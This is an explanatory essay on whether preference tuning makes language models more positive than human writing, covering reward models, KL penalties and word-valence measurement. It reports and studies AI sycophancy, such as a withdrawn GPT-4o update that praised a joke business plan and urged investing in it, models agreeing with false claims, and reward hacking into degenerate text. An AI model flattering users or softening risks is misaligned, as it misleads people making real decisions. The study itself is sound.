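# Does preference tuning make language models more positive than people?

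## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text and then go through further training that shapes how they answer questions. Part of this is preference tuning, in which people or other AI systems judge which of a model's answers is better, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If the judges tend to prefer answers that are pleasant to read, a tuned model could end up more positive than people are when they write for the same purpose. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) suggests that training on human feedback "may implicitly favor emotionally positive utterances", which could explain an over-positive tone in the conversations that models write. The worry is that a cheerful tone, which does little harm by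 itself, comes with flattery, softened bad news and understated risk.

Suppose someone with £20,000 in savings plans to leave their job and open a shop that sells only scented candles. The rent is £3,000 a month, and they ask a chatbot whether the plan is good. A neutral answer might be: "Your savings would cover less than seven months' rent, and it's unclear where customers would come from. The plan is weak as it stands." A warm answer can make the same judgement: "Leaving a steady job is a big step, and it makes sense to want a second opinion first. Your savings would cover less than seven months' rent, though, and it isn't clear yet where customers would come from. I wouldn't sign the lease." An over-favourable answer might be: "This is a brilliant plan, and you clearly have a gift for business. Shops like this usually turn a profit within a few months."

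That last answer is barely exaggerated. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained about this kind of reply. The software developer Simon Willison described a favourite example on his blog. The model called a joke business idea "absolutely brilliant" and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. OpenAI said the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

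### Four things people call positive

Researchers use "positive" for at least four properties of a text, and an answer can have any one of them without the others. The over-favourable answer about the candle shop has several at once, so it is a poor guide to what the word means.

| Sense of "positive" | Where to look for it | An answer with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant words | The vocabulary, whatever the sentence means | "Happy customers and lovely candles will not pay this rent." |
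| Warm tone | The manner towards the reader | "I'm sorry, I know this is hard to hear: the shop will probably fail." |
| Favourable verdict on the user | The judgement of the person or their work | "The plan meets the criteria. Proceed." |
| Optimistic statement of fact | A claim about the world, set against the evidence | "Failure rate for shops of this type: 2 per cent." (The true rate is far higher.) |

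The differences matter for measurement. A program that averages the valence of words (how pleasant or unpleasant people rate them) would score the first answer in the table high and the last one low, although the last is the one that could cost someone their savings.

Warmth and praise often occur together, so they need to be distinguished carefully. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as a positive evaluation of the user's qualities, performance or products. "I understand why you feel that way" is warm but evaluates nothing, whereas "That is a brilliant insight" is praise. In their account, whether praise is excessive depends on the circumstances. Strong encouragement suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but the same words to an engineer are flattery. A favourable verdict is therefore not evidence of a fault until someone has established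 what the work deserved, and an optimistic forecast is not a fault if the evidence supports it.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, overlaps with these four senses but doesn't match any of them. OpenAI said the GPT-4o update it withdrew was also "fueling anger" and "reinforcing negative emotions". A model that joins in a user's anger is sycophantic, but the text it writes is unpleasant.

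Although these properties are distinct, training a model for one could also increase the others. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested this directly by comparing original models with versions trained for warmth and counting how often each accepted a user's false belief.

### How a model gets from predicting text to pleasing raters

Every such system starts as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything before it. A base model only continues text. Given the candle-shop question, it might produce another question, or the sort of reply, friendly or rude, that such questions tend to get on forums.

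Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer by having it imitate example answers written by people. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is rarely one correct answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the reason for the next step is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

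Those comparisons are the preference data. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements, in which models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't include a reason. The rater may have known the right name, or may have liked the caution or the fuller sentences. The same uncertainty applies to every row of the data, which makes it hard to tell whether raters reward positivity.

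Developers then train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. They usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, the one that predicts the next token, and fitting a layer that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Suppose the warm answer about the candle shop has a score of 2.5 and the neutral answer 2.0. The difference is 0.5, and the logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the warm answer about 62 times in 100. Scores of 102.5 and 102.0 would give the same prediction. As Liu and colleagues stress, only differences matter, so a single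 score means nothing on its own. Training searches for the scores that would make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the model finds strings that score highly and that nobody would want to read. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximise for an answer y to a question x is

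r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of that logarithm over the model's own answers.) With beta at 0.1, making an answer twice as likely as it was under the reference model costs about 0.07 points of reward. A small but consistent gap in scores can thus shift a model's habits a good deal when beta is low.

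In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a model for text that a classifier of product reviews rated as positive. When they dropped the penalty, the model produced text like "easily easily easily!", the kind of output the penalty prevents. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) allows the reference model to be either the fine-tuned model or the original base model. The choice matters for positivity because the penalty pulls the model being tuned towards the reference model's tone.

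Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities, raising those of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A bias in the preference data can therefore reach the model this way too.

Real development is more complicated than a single pass through these stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies keep revising their preference data and reward models. AI judges now supply some of the comparisons, so any biases they have enter the data. Post-training, which means all training after the base model, can also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste.

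In one task studied by Ziegler and colleagues, the instructions told raters to choose the "most positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book, and the tuned model wrote happier continuations. This shows that raters can make a model more positive when asked to. The disputed claim is that raters tend to favor the nicer answer even when their instructions say to pick the better one.

### The links in the claim

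The full claim consists of five linked statements. Each needs its own evidence, and each has an observation that would count against it.

1. People's language is already positive. This fixes the zero point, because a model that imitates cheerful text will write cheerful text with no tuning at all. A broad sample of human writing in which pleasant words were no more common than unpleasant ones would refute it. The statement also supplies the main rival explanation for positive models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, who asked models how winning and losing money would feel, set the two explanations side by side and used a base model to separate them. A lean that the base model already has cannot come from preference tuning. It may still grow during tuning, so finding it in the base model does not clear the later stages.

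2. Raters favour positive answers of equal quality. Equal quality is the hard part. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" contains unpleasant words, and it loses to a helpful answer because it is useless. Winning answers can therefore be more positive than losing ones, on average, even if no rater cares about tone. The refuting observation would come from matched pairs: answers with the same content, one worded more positively, between which raters split evenly or choose the plainer. Even then an average can mislead. The standard formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality, whereas Liu and colleagues point to differences in expertise, attention and values, and an even split may hide one group that likes warmth and another that finds it grating.

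3. Reward models learn this preference, or enlarge it. If a reward model gives matched answers the same score, it has not learned the preference. Enlargement is a stronger statement and needs a human figure for comparison. When raters choose the more positive answer 60 times in 100, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score gap of about 0.4; a gap of that size is a faithful copy, and only a larger one would be enlargement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) supplies a design for the test. It alters one feature of an answer at a time, length or jargon for instance, and compares the reward model's choices with those of people.

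4. Tuned models exceed human writing. The quantity at issue is the positivity gap: the valence of model text minus the valence of human text written for the same purpose. A gap of zero or less, in text of the same register (a kind of writing with its own conventions, such as academic prose or chat), would refute the statement for that register. A gap that was just as large before preference tuning would leave the model more positive than people and yet acquit preference tuning of causing it. For that reason a comparison of a base model with a finished chatbot is too coarse. It lumps together supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and everything else, and the example answers that people wrote for fine-tuning may have been warm to begin with.

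5. The excess causes flattery, softened bad news or understated risk. A correlation would be weak support, since raters who enjoy pleasant words may separately enjoy praise, and both would then rise in the same model with neither causing the other. An intervention is more telling. If researchers make a model's wording plainer and its verdicts on bad business plans stay just as generous, the wording was not the cause. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran an experiment of this type on neighbouring behaviours, strengthening or weakening one inside the model and counting whether the others moved. Their example of why the question arises is a reply that calls the user brilliant and then agrees that 18 − 12 = 5. The praise and the false agreement appear together there, but a model could easily produce either one alone.

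The statement about human writing can be true while the two about raters and reward models are false, because developers may want a warm model and say so. In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a 2025 announcement of the company's public rules for how its models should behave, the default style is "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Under the same rules, the model should be restrained with praise and act as a "firm sounding board" for ideas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI has since reorganised the rules around five values, as it explained in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A model built to the 2025 rules could therefore have a warmer tone by design, but undeserved favourable verdicts would go against those rules.

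A bias among raters can also fail to reach the finished model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed mathematically how this works for agreement with a user's beliefs. For the raters' bias to reach the model, it has to produce a gap in the learned reward, and among the answers the starting model gives, those that agree with the user have to earn more on average than the others. If the other answers earn more on average, their analysis predicts that tuning will at first make the model less agreeable, even if some raters liked agreement.

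## Choosing a human baseline: how positive is ordinary language?

The measured gap in positivity between a model and people depends as much on which human text the tester picks as on the model. Almost any chatbot looks more positive than angry forum posts, but the same chatbot may look less positive than holiday brochures. Ordinary language may itself lean positive, so a neutral score isn't a safe default baseline either.

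### The Pollyanna hypothesis

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which holds that human communication leans positive everywhere. They argued from small studies in several cultures that positive words are more common than negative ones, have more varied uses and are easier to learn. Later studies using other word lists had mixed results, which Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, attribute to how the lists were made. Experts had picked the words, so the balance of positive and negative words reflected their choices more than how people speak.

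Their remedy was to choose words by how often people use them. In *Positivity of the English language* (2012), an earlier study by some of the same team, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues took the 5,000 most common words from each of four collections: Twitter, Google Books, the *New York Times* and song lyrics. They merged these into a list of 10,222 words and paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (least happy) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most happy). Each word got 50 ratings. "Laughter" had the highest average, 8.50, and "terrorist" had the lowest, 1.30, while "the" averaged 4.98. In all four collections, most words scored above 5.

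Dodds and colleagues then extended the method to 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including Russian books, Korean tweets and Arabic film subtitles. They used about 10,000 words per language and collected about five million ratings from native speakers. The median word scored above 5 in every collection.

Even within English, how far above neutral the words score varies a good deal between corpora. The table covers the 5,000 most common words in each corpus and counts each word once. The shares come from Kloumann and colleagues, and the averages are calculated from the straight lines that Dodds and colleagues fitted to the same scores.

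| English corpus | Words scoring above 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books | 78.8% | 5.54 |
| *New York Times* | 78.4% | 5.51 |
| Twitter | 72.0% | 5.48 |
| Song lyrics | 64.1% | 5.30 |

Dodds and colleagues rank all 24 corpora by the positivity of their median word. English books come sixth and English lyrics twenty-second, so rank can vary widely by register within one language. The order of registers also differs between languages, as books have a higher median than Twitter in English but a lower one in Russian.

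The spread between languages is wider. For the most common words, the fitted score runs from 5.21 in Chinese books to 6.10 in Spanish web pages. Part of that difference probably comes from the raters. Dodds and colleagues ran words through Google Translate and back, kept those that returned unchanged, and compared the scores between pairs of languages. The scores correlated well (0.73 to 0.89), but raters in different languages used the scale differently. The Spanish raters, who lived in Mexico, scored pleasant words higher than the Chinese raters did. Their fitted line matches a Chinese score of 6 with a Spanish score of about 7.2, but a Chinese score of 4 with a Spanish score of about 4.0.

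"Universal" in the paper's title refers to the vocabularies of these ten languages. Dodds and colleagues say that individual texts need not lean positive. The last tenth of *Moby Dick* scores well below the first quarter, mainly because words such as "die", "shot" and "evil" become more frequent.

### From word scores to a score for a text

To score a whole text, Dodds and colleagues average the scores of its words, counting each word as often as it occurs:

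h(T) = Σ f(w) · h(w) / Σ f(w)

Here f(w) is the number of times word w appears in text T, and h(w) is its rating. Take a lukewarm verdict on the candle shop: "Not the best, not the worst." The word scores are in a table by Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*: "not" 3.86, "the" 4.98, "best" 7.18 and "worst" 2.10. (The short letter, *Reply to Garcia et al*, which they published in a journal, gives "best" as 7.26, the same figure as "greatest", which looks like a slip.) "Not" and "the" occur twice each, so the score is

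(2 × 3.86 + 2 × 4.98 + 7.18 + 2.10) / 6 = 4.49

This is a little below neutral, which seems fair. The method does worse on the two halves of the verdict taken separately.

Common words like "the" and "of" score close to 5 and pull every text's average towards the middle. To get a stronger signal, Dodds and colleagues drop all words that score between 3 and 7 and average the rest. The last column below shows the effect.

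| Phrase | All words | Only words at 3 or below, or 7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| The best | 6.08 | 7.18 |
| Not the best | 5.34 | 7.18 |
| Not the worst | 3.65 | 2.10 |
| The worst | 3.54 | 2.10 |

The complaint "not the best" scores above neutral, while the faint praise "not the worst" scores nearly as low as "the worst". Filtering out the middle words also removes "not", so the negation no longer affects the score at all. Scores from different filters are therefore not comparable, and a tester has to apply the same filter to the model's text and the human text.

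Some of these errors matter less in large samples of text. Dodds and colleagues scored novels in stretches of 10,000 words. For *Moby Dick* they left out "cried" and "Coffin", because in that book "cried" usually means "shouted" and "Coffin" is a surname, but they report that such exclusions make no noticeable difference to a book's overall curve. In large collections, small differences can be meaningful. In *Gauging the happiness benefit of US urban parks through Twitter*, tweets from city parks average 5.96 and control tweets 5.86. The words behind the difference are about what one would expect, with more "beautiful" and "fun" in the parks and less "hate".

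A few very common words can also dominate the result. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* reports that "lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive-emotion words that one standard word list found in tweets from American counties. Counties that used these words more were, if anything, less happy and poorer. With the word scores of Dodds and colleagues, the correlation between a county's tweets and its happiness in Gallup polls was −0.07, and it rose to 0.16 after the most frequent misleading words were removed. Dodds and colleagues, however, report strong correlations with Gallup results for states and cities. Whichever finding is closer to the truth, a high word score is weak evidence of how the writer feels.

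The best protection is to look at the words. Because the score is a weighted sum, the difference between a model's text and a human text splits exactly into one contribution per word:

contribution of w = (p_model(w) − p_human(w)) × (h(w) − h_human)

where p is the word's share of each text and h_human is the human text's average. Suppose "best" makes up 0.5 per cent of the model's words and 0.1 per cent of the human ones, and the human average is 5.5. Its contribution is 0.004 × 1.68, or about 0.007 points. Adding up all such contributions gives the whole gap. If most of it comes from a stock phrase such as "happy to help", the tester has found a habit of greeting. That is a real difference from people, but a narrower one than a lean across the whole vocabulary.

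### The dispute over ratings and frequency

The main critics of this work are David Garcia, Antonios Garas and Frank Schweitzer. They agree that people use positive words more than negative ones, but they disagree about how to show it, because counting distinct words can give a different result from counting every use. For example, "good good good awful dreadful vile" contains one distinct positive word and three distinct negative ones, but three uses of each kind. A language could therefore have more negative words than positive ones even if people used the positive ones more often.

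In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2012) found that people use positive words more often than negative ones. They took three established word lists, in English, German and Spanish, each compiled to cover the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average English word scored 0.048, close to neutral. When they weighted each word by how often it appears on the web, the average rose to 0.314. The German average rose from 0.021 to 0.200 and the Spanish average from −0.065 to 0.238.

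On the 1 to 9 scale, English shifts from about 5.2 to 6.3, and 6.3 is far above anything in the table of English corpora. The list consists largely of words with some emotional charge and leaves out most of the neutral words in real sentences. The figure therefore shows that when people use a charged word, it tends to be a pleasant one, but it doesn't estimate how positive English text is. Web text also has quirks, such as the unusually frequent use of "home", presumably because so many pages have a link with that name. Garcia and colleagues found similar, somewhat weaker results with word counts from books.

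They also distrusted the Mechanical Turk ratings. People who have no strong view tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, and many people like to appear happy. Either habit would push the scores up. In a 2015 letter, they argued that the ten-language study had marked its rating scale with cartoon faces, and that people tend to see an unsmiling face as slightly negative, which could push ratings of neutral words upwards. Grammatical words such as pronouns and prepositions should all be neutral, yet their scores leaned positive. They also said that positivity does depend on frequency if one fits a line against the logarithm of a word's frequency instead of its rank (most common, second most common and so on).

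Dodds and colleagues answered each point. The list of grammatical words that Garcia and colleagues used includes "best", "worst" and "greatest", which are not neutral, whereas "the" and "to" both scored 4.98, close to neutral. On the words that their survey shares with another large survey, the medians differ by only 0.07. An older survey that also used cartoon figures produced lower scores than that other large survey on the words they share (a median of 5.29 against 5.44), even though the cartoon faces were supposed to raise scores.

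The argument about frequency is harder to follow because the two sides' lines for English books slope in opposite directions:

h = 0.089 · log₁₀(frequency) + 4.85

h = −0.0000304 · rank + 5.62

A high rank number means a rare word, so in both equations more common words have slightly higher happiness scores. In the fit that Garcia and colleagues prefer, a word ten times as common scores 0.089 higher. In the fit by rank, the 5,000th most common word scores about 0.15 lower than the most common one. Dodds and colleagues had called positivity "largely" independent of frequency, which is a reasonable description for books under either fit.

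In the reply, Spearman's correlation between word frequency and happiness is 0.201 in the data of Garcia and colleagues but only 0.013 in the original book data. This correlation uses only the order of the words, so apart from its sign it is the same whether one measures frequency, its logarithm or its rank. The difference must therefore come from which words were included, which suggests that the disagreement does too. Garcia and colleagues had looked up the merged English list in Google Books, including words popular on Twitter, such as "lolz" and "bieber". Dodds and colleagues object that this makes an arbitrary sample of the rarer words in books, and the Spearman figures support that objection.

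Overly generous raters are less of a problem for comparing a model's text with human text than for claiming that human language is above neutral. If the survey rated every word 0.2 too high, both texts would score 0.2 higher and the gap between them would not change. The ratings would distort the gap only if they were too high for particular words and the model used those words more often than people do. Inconsistent weighting is a more serious problem, because counting each distinct word once in one text and every use of a word in the other will produce a gap by itself.

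### Positive words in negative reviews

A text can contain many positive words and still be a complaint. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) counted positive and negative words in English reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, consumer goods and scientific papers. Negative reviews had more negative words and fewer positive words than positive reviews did, but in every dataset they still had more positive words than negative ones.

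Aithal and Tan examined negation as a possible explanation. People often call something they dislike "not good" or "not clean" instead of "bad" or "dirty". Reviewers of scientific papers do this especially often. In their negative reviews, a negation came directly before a positive word about 20 times as often as before a negative one, in phrases like "not clear" and "not convincing". Boucher and Osgood had found the same pattern within single words, where negative prefixes attach more readily to positive words, as in "unhappy", than to negative ones, as in "non-violent".

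Direct negation explains only a little of the effect. On average, 11.3 per cent of the positive words in negative reviews come straight after a negation. The restaurant reviews had 0.389 positive words per sentence, of which only 0.033 followed a negation. Counting neighbouring words misses many less direct negations, such as "nor is the food great" or "fail to support", so Aithal and Tan trained a classifier to recognise negative reviews and ran it on single sentences. Among sentences in negative reviews that contained a positive word, it classified 65.1 per cent as negative.

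They infer that most of these positive words are negated in some way. The result doesn't fully support this, because a sentence containing a positive word can be negative for other reasons. In their own example of a bad restaurant review, a customer "was excited to try this place" and came away disappointed. The word "excited" isn't negated there, and the customer's real excitement is part of the complaint. The classifier also labelled 73.1 per cent of all sentences in negative reviews as negative, so sentences with a positive word were still somewhat less likely than average to be negative. Negation, contrast and some honest praise all seem to contribute to the positive words in negative reviews, but the figures don't show how much each does.

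Aithal and Tan also report a reviewer's suspicion that people who rate a word by itself may think of its nicest meaning. If so, part of the Pollyanna effect would come from the rating task. For example, "fresh" sounds pleasant alone but less so in "the fish was not fresh".

A tester who only counts positive and negative words can't tell a model's polite rejection from a favourable verdict. If a model writes "this isn't the strongest plan" where a person would write "this is a weak plan", the model will score as more positive, although the two judgements may be equally severe. To compare their severity, the tester needs people or a classifier to judge whole sentences.

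### Why negative information still weighs more

Psychologists have also collected a great deal of evidence for a negativity bias, which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman reviewed in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001). They argued that bad events affect people more than good events of the same size, and that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. In their best-known example, brief contact with a cockroach ruins a delicious meal, but no amount of contact with delicious food makes a plate of cockroaches appetising. They also argued that people distinguish more finely among bad things than among good ones.

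The Pollyanna hypothesis is about how often people use positive words, while negativity bias is about how much each negative thing affects them, so both can be true. If a shopkeeper gets eight compliments and two complaints in a day, and each complaint affects her as much as four compliments, the day feels balanced to her even though 80 per cent of the comments were positive. Rozin and Royzman evidently saw no conflict, since they later worked on a study of seven pairs of opposite adjectives which found that people use the positive ones more. Kloumann and colleagues also consider their result compatible with negative emotions being more potent and more varied.

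Rarity may partly explain why bad news grips people. Information theory measures how informative a word is by the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare words carry more information than common ones. Garcia and colleagues found that more pleasant words tend to carry less information, with correlations of −0.37 in English, −0.33 in German and −0.40 in Spanish. A word's informativeness also depends on context. "Violent" is more informative in a sentence about rabbits, where it is less expected, than in one about murderers. If most talk is mildly pleasant, an unpleasant word gives the listener more information. This account fits the data, but the correlation can't show that rarity is the cause.

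An average over words, then, measures how frequent pleasant words are, and is a poor guide to a reader's overall impression. In the warm answer about the candle shop, the single sentence "I wouldn't sign the lease" could outweigh all the sympathy before it. Two texts with the same average may leave quite different impressions if one has a blunt sentence and the other has mild doubts throughout.

### What to hold constant

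It is best to choose the human baseline before scoring any text, because the available baselines differ enough to change the answer. If a model's 5,000 most common words had an average positivity score of 5.45, the model would be more positive than song lyrics (5.30) but less positive than English books (5.54). The human text should be in the same register as the model's, so neither baseline is suitable for a chatbot giving advice.

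Matching the register of human and model text does not ensure that their topics match. People use different words to answer questions about illness than questions about holidays, and on Twitter, people's posts scored 0.10 points more positive when they were in a park. If the model gets cheerful prompts while the human sample covers everything people happened to write about, the difference in topics will look like a difference in temperament. Gloomy prompts can instead hide a real difference. Parallel corpora, in which people and models respond to the same prompts, remove this problem.

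Even with the same prompt, people may be writing for different purposes, so the tester has to choose whose reply to the candle-shop question serves as the human baseline. A stranger on a forum owes the asker nothing and may be curt. A friend may be too kind, and a bank's business adviser has reasons to be careful. Forum replies would make almost any chatbot look warm, and a friend's reply could make a flattering chatbot look normal. The adviser is probably the closest match to what people want from a chatbot, but that is a judgement about what chatbots are for, and the tester should state it.

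A writer's purpose includes the verdict they set out to give. Suppose that favourable restaurant reviews score 6.0 and unfavourable ones 5.4, whoever writes them. If people write 70 favourable reviews in 100 and the model writes 90, the human average is 5.82 and the model's is 5.94. The gap of 0.12 comes entirely from the model's more favourable verdicts, since it words each kind of review exactly as people do. That may well be worth knowing about, but it isn't evidence of more positive wording. To isolate the wording, the tester can ask the model for one-star reviews and compare them with human one-star reviews. The comparison also needs to account for length. Aithal and Tan found that negative reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, so raw counts of positive words would make negative reviews look more positive than they are. They compared rates per sentence and per word instead.

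The baseline text must also be written by people. Samples from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may contain model output, which would make the difference between models and people look smaller. Older text avoids this problem but reflects older topics and manners.

Language is the easiest condition to get wrong without noticing, because many word lists and baselines are in English. Comparing a model's Spanish answers with human Chinese text would produce a large gap just because Spanish and Chinese raters score words differently. Translating everything into English first would not fix this, since translation may change the tone and some words change meaning. Dodds and colleagues found that "lying", which their English raters took to mean telling lies, became the Spanish for lying down. Both texts should stay in their original language, and native speakers of that language should score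 the words.

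## Measuring the gap between model text and human text

Even with a human baseline, the result can depend on the choice of measure. Two research teams had models revise the same collection of student essays but scored the revisions differently. One found that positive language rose by 37 to 54 per cent, and the other found no positivity bias.

### What each instrument picks up

The word lists in the previous section rate how pleasant each word is, while other lists only sort words into categories. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from Canada's National Research Council, marks English words as positive or negative and links them to eight emotions, such as trust and fear. Positive and negative words are counted separately, so both counts can rise in the same text, which an average would hide. No list of this kind handles context well. Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models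 Elaborate*, add that literary text is difficult for both word lists and neural classifiers.

VADER, a popular program for scoring short informal texts, adds some rules to a word list. When a negation comes just before a rated word, VADER reverses the word's sign and shrinks its rating by about a quarter. "Not the best" therefore scores −0.52 and "not the worst" 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas simple averaging of word scores put the two phrases the wrong way round. The weakness is elsewhere. VADER adds the ratings up instead of averaging them, and then squeezes the total s onto its scale:

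score = s / √(s² + 15)

"Good" has a rating of 1.9, so a message with one "good" and no other rated words scores 0.44, and a message with three scores 0.83. So if a model writes longer messages than people do, it can score as more positive even with the same share of pleasant words.

Emotion classifiers are neural networks trained on sentences labelled by people. GoEmotions, for example, was trained on 58,000 Reddit comments and gives each sentence a separate probability for each of 28 categories, including approval, admiration and disapproval. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, apply it to academic prose. It gives a human sentence about freezing and thawing in scrubland, qualified with "at least" and "usually", a 97 per cent probability of being neutral. It gives a GPT-4o sentence about an approach that "exemplifies a necessary shift" a 99 per cent probability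 of approval. The classifier detects evaluation but almost no hedging. Because it was trained on forum comments, it may also count a stock courtesy as approval when any journal reader would skip over it.

A language model can judge a whole paragraph instead, but the result depends on the definitions in its instructions. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) instructs GPT-4.1 to count a text as positive if it presents something as "good, helpful, safe, beneficial" or otherwise favourable. Under that definition, "A shorter lease would be safer" is positive, although it isn't cheerful. Advice consists largely of such sentences, so this rubric would make almost any adviser look positive.

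Whatever the instrument, two samples of human writing will not score exactly the same, and a tester needs to know how far apart they normally are. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a good design for this. For each register, it compares the distance between model text and human text with the distance between two random samples of the human text. Fundal and colleagues provide some figures on valence from stories that two authors wrote in alternating turns. When both authors were people, their average valence differed by 0.041. When one was a model the difference was 0.060, and when both were copies of the same model it was 0.028. Much of the difference between a person and a model is thus no larger than one would expect between two students. (The figures ignore direction, so they don't show whether the model was the happier partner.)

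### Academic prose, and the drop after GPT-4o

The best-matched comparison comes from HAP-E-2, a corpus that Mansfield and colleagues use in the same work. It starts from 8,290 human texts in six registers: academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech, and television and film scripts. Each of 12 models receives about 500 words of a text and writes the next 500, which the researchers compare with the human author's own continuation. The two continuations therefore have the same topic and register. The table gives the GoEmotions results for academic prose.

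| Writer | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 73.0% |

Approval is 3.8 times as common in GPT-4o's text as in the human text, and about twice as common in GPT-5 Mini's. The excess over the human rate falls by about two-thirds, from 23.4 percentage points to 8.0. Admiration falls from 5.5 times the human rate in GPT-4o's text to slightly below the human rate in GPT-5 Mini's. GPT-5 Mini is a small model and GPT-4o was a full-sized one, so the drop may reflect size as well as generation. Either way, a tuned model need not have an excess as large as GPT-4o's.

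A gap is also easiest to see in academic prose, because human academics express so little approval in print. Across all six registers, GPT-4o expressed about twice as much approval and admiration as people did.

The task was to continue someone else's article, so an assistant's duty to be encouraging does little to excuse these results. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the prompt for the original version of the corpus included an instruction to use "the same style, tone, and diction" as the human text. A better objection is that the model and human sentences may belong to different parts of an article. One of GPT-4o's examples begins "The marriage of these approaches fosters a more nuanced appreciation", which sounds like a closing paragraph, where human academics also show some enthusiasm. The original prompt did specify that the text need not end after 500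 words. If GPT-4o concluded its passages anyway, while the human writers went on to describe their samples, some of the gap comes from comparing conclusions with methods sections.

Mansfield and colleagues put these results under the heading "Sycophancy Quantified", but no user is involved. The approval is for methods, findings and whole fields of research. The classifier measures something closest to pleasant wording, mixed with some over-optimistic claims about the world. It does not measure warmth towards a reader or praise of the reader's work.

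GPT-4o stands out in other data as well. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average VADER scores per sentence of 0.135 for human texts, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score is nearly twice the human one, but the other two models are so close to it that the difference might not matter. Someone who tested only GPT-4o would therefore overestimate the gap for the other models.

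### Conversations without much conflict

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compares models with people in chat. Eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families played characters in group conversations, and VADER scored their messages and those in two collections of human chats. The models were more positive than people in every comparison except that between OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the human chats in TopicalChat, one of the collections, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.971). DeepSeek's reasoning model also scored lower than the models without a reasoning stage. The samples contain hundreds of thousands of messages, enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant, so the null result is informative but the other p-values are little guide to the size of the gaps.

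The people in both collections were paid workers on Mechanical Turk. For PersonaChat, each worker received a five-sentence character description and chatted in that role with a stranger. For TopicalChat, pairs of workers read encyclopedia passages, fun facts and newspaper articles, then talked about them for at least 20 turns. Strangers doing a job together are probably more polite than friends or rivals, so the gap between the models and everyday conversation could be larger than the one in the study. But the models also discussed debate questions and subjects they made up, so the topics differed too, and nothing was at stake in the simulated rooms.

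The human chats contained more emotion words, negation and disagreement than the models' chats, according to LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. These results can fit with VADER's, because people's emotion words may be a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant ones. VADER also counts "good" as negative after "not", so the models' higher positivity scores may partly reflect less disagreement.

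Agreement may also build up over a conversation. As the researchers increased the number of copies of a small Llama model in one room to as many as 32, the tone became steadily more positive once the group was larger than five. Each message responds to others that are already agreeable, so a simulated group's score is a poor estimate of how positive a single answer to a user would be.

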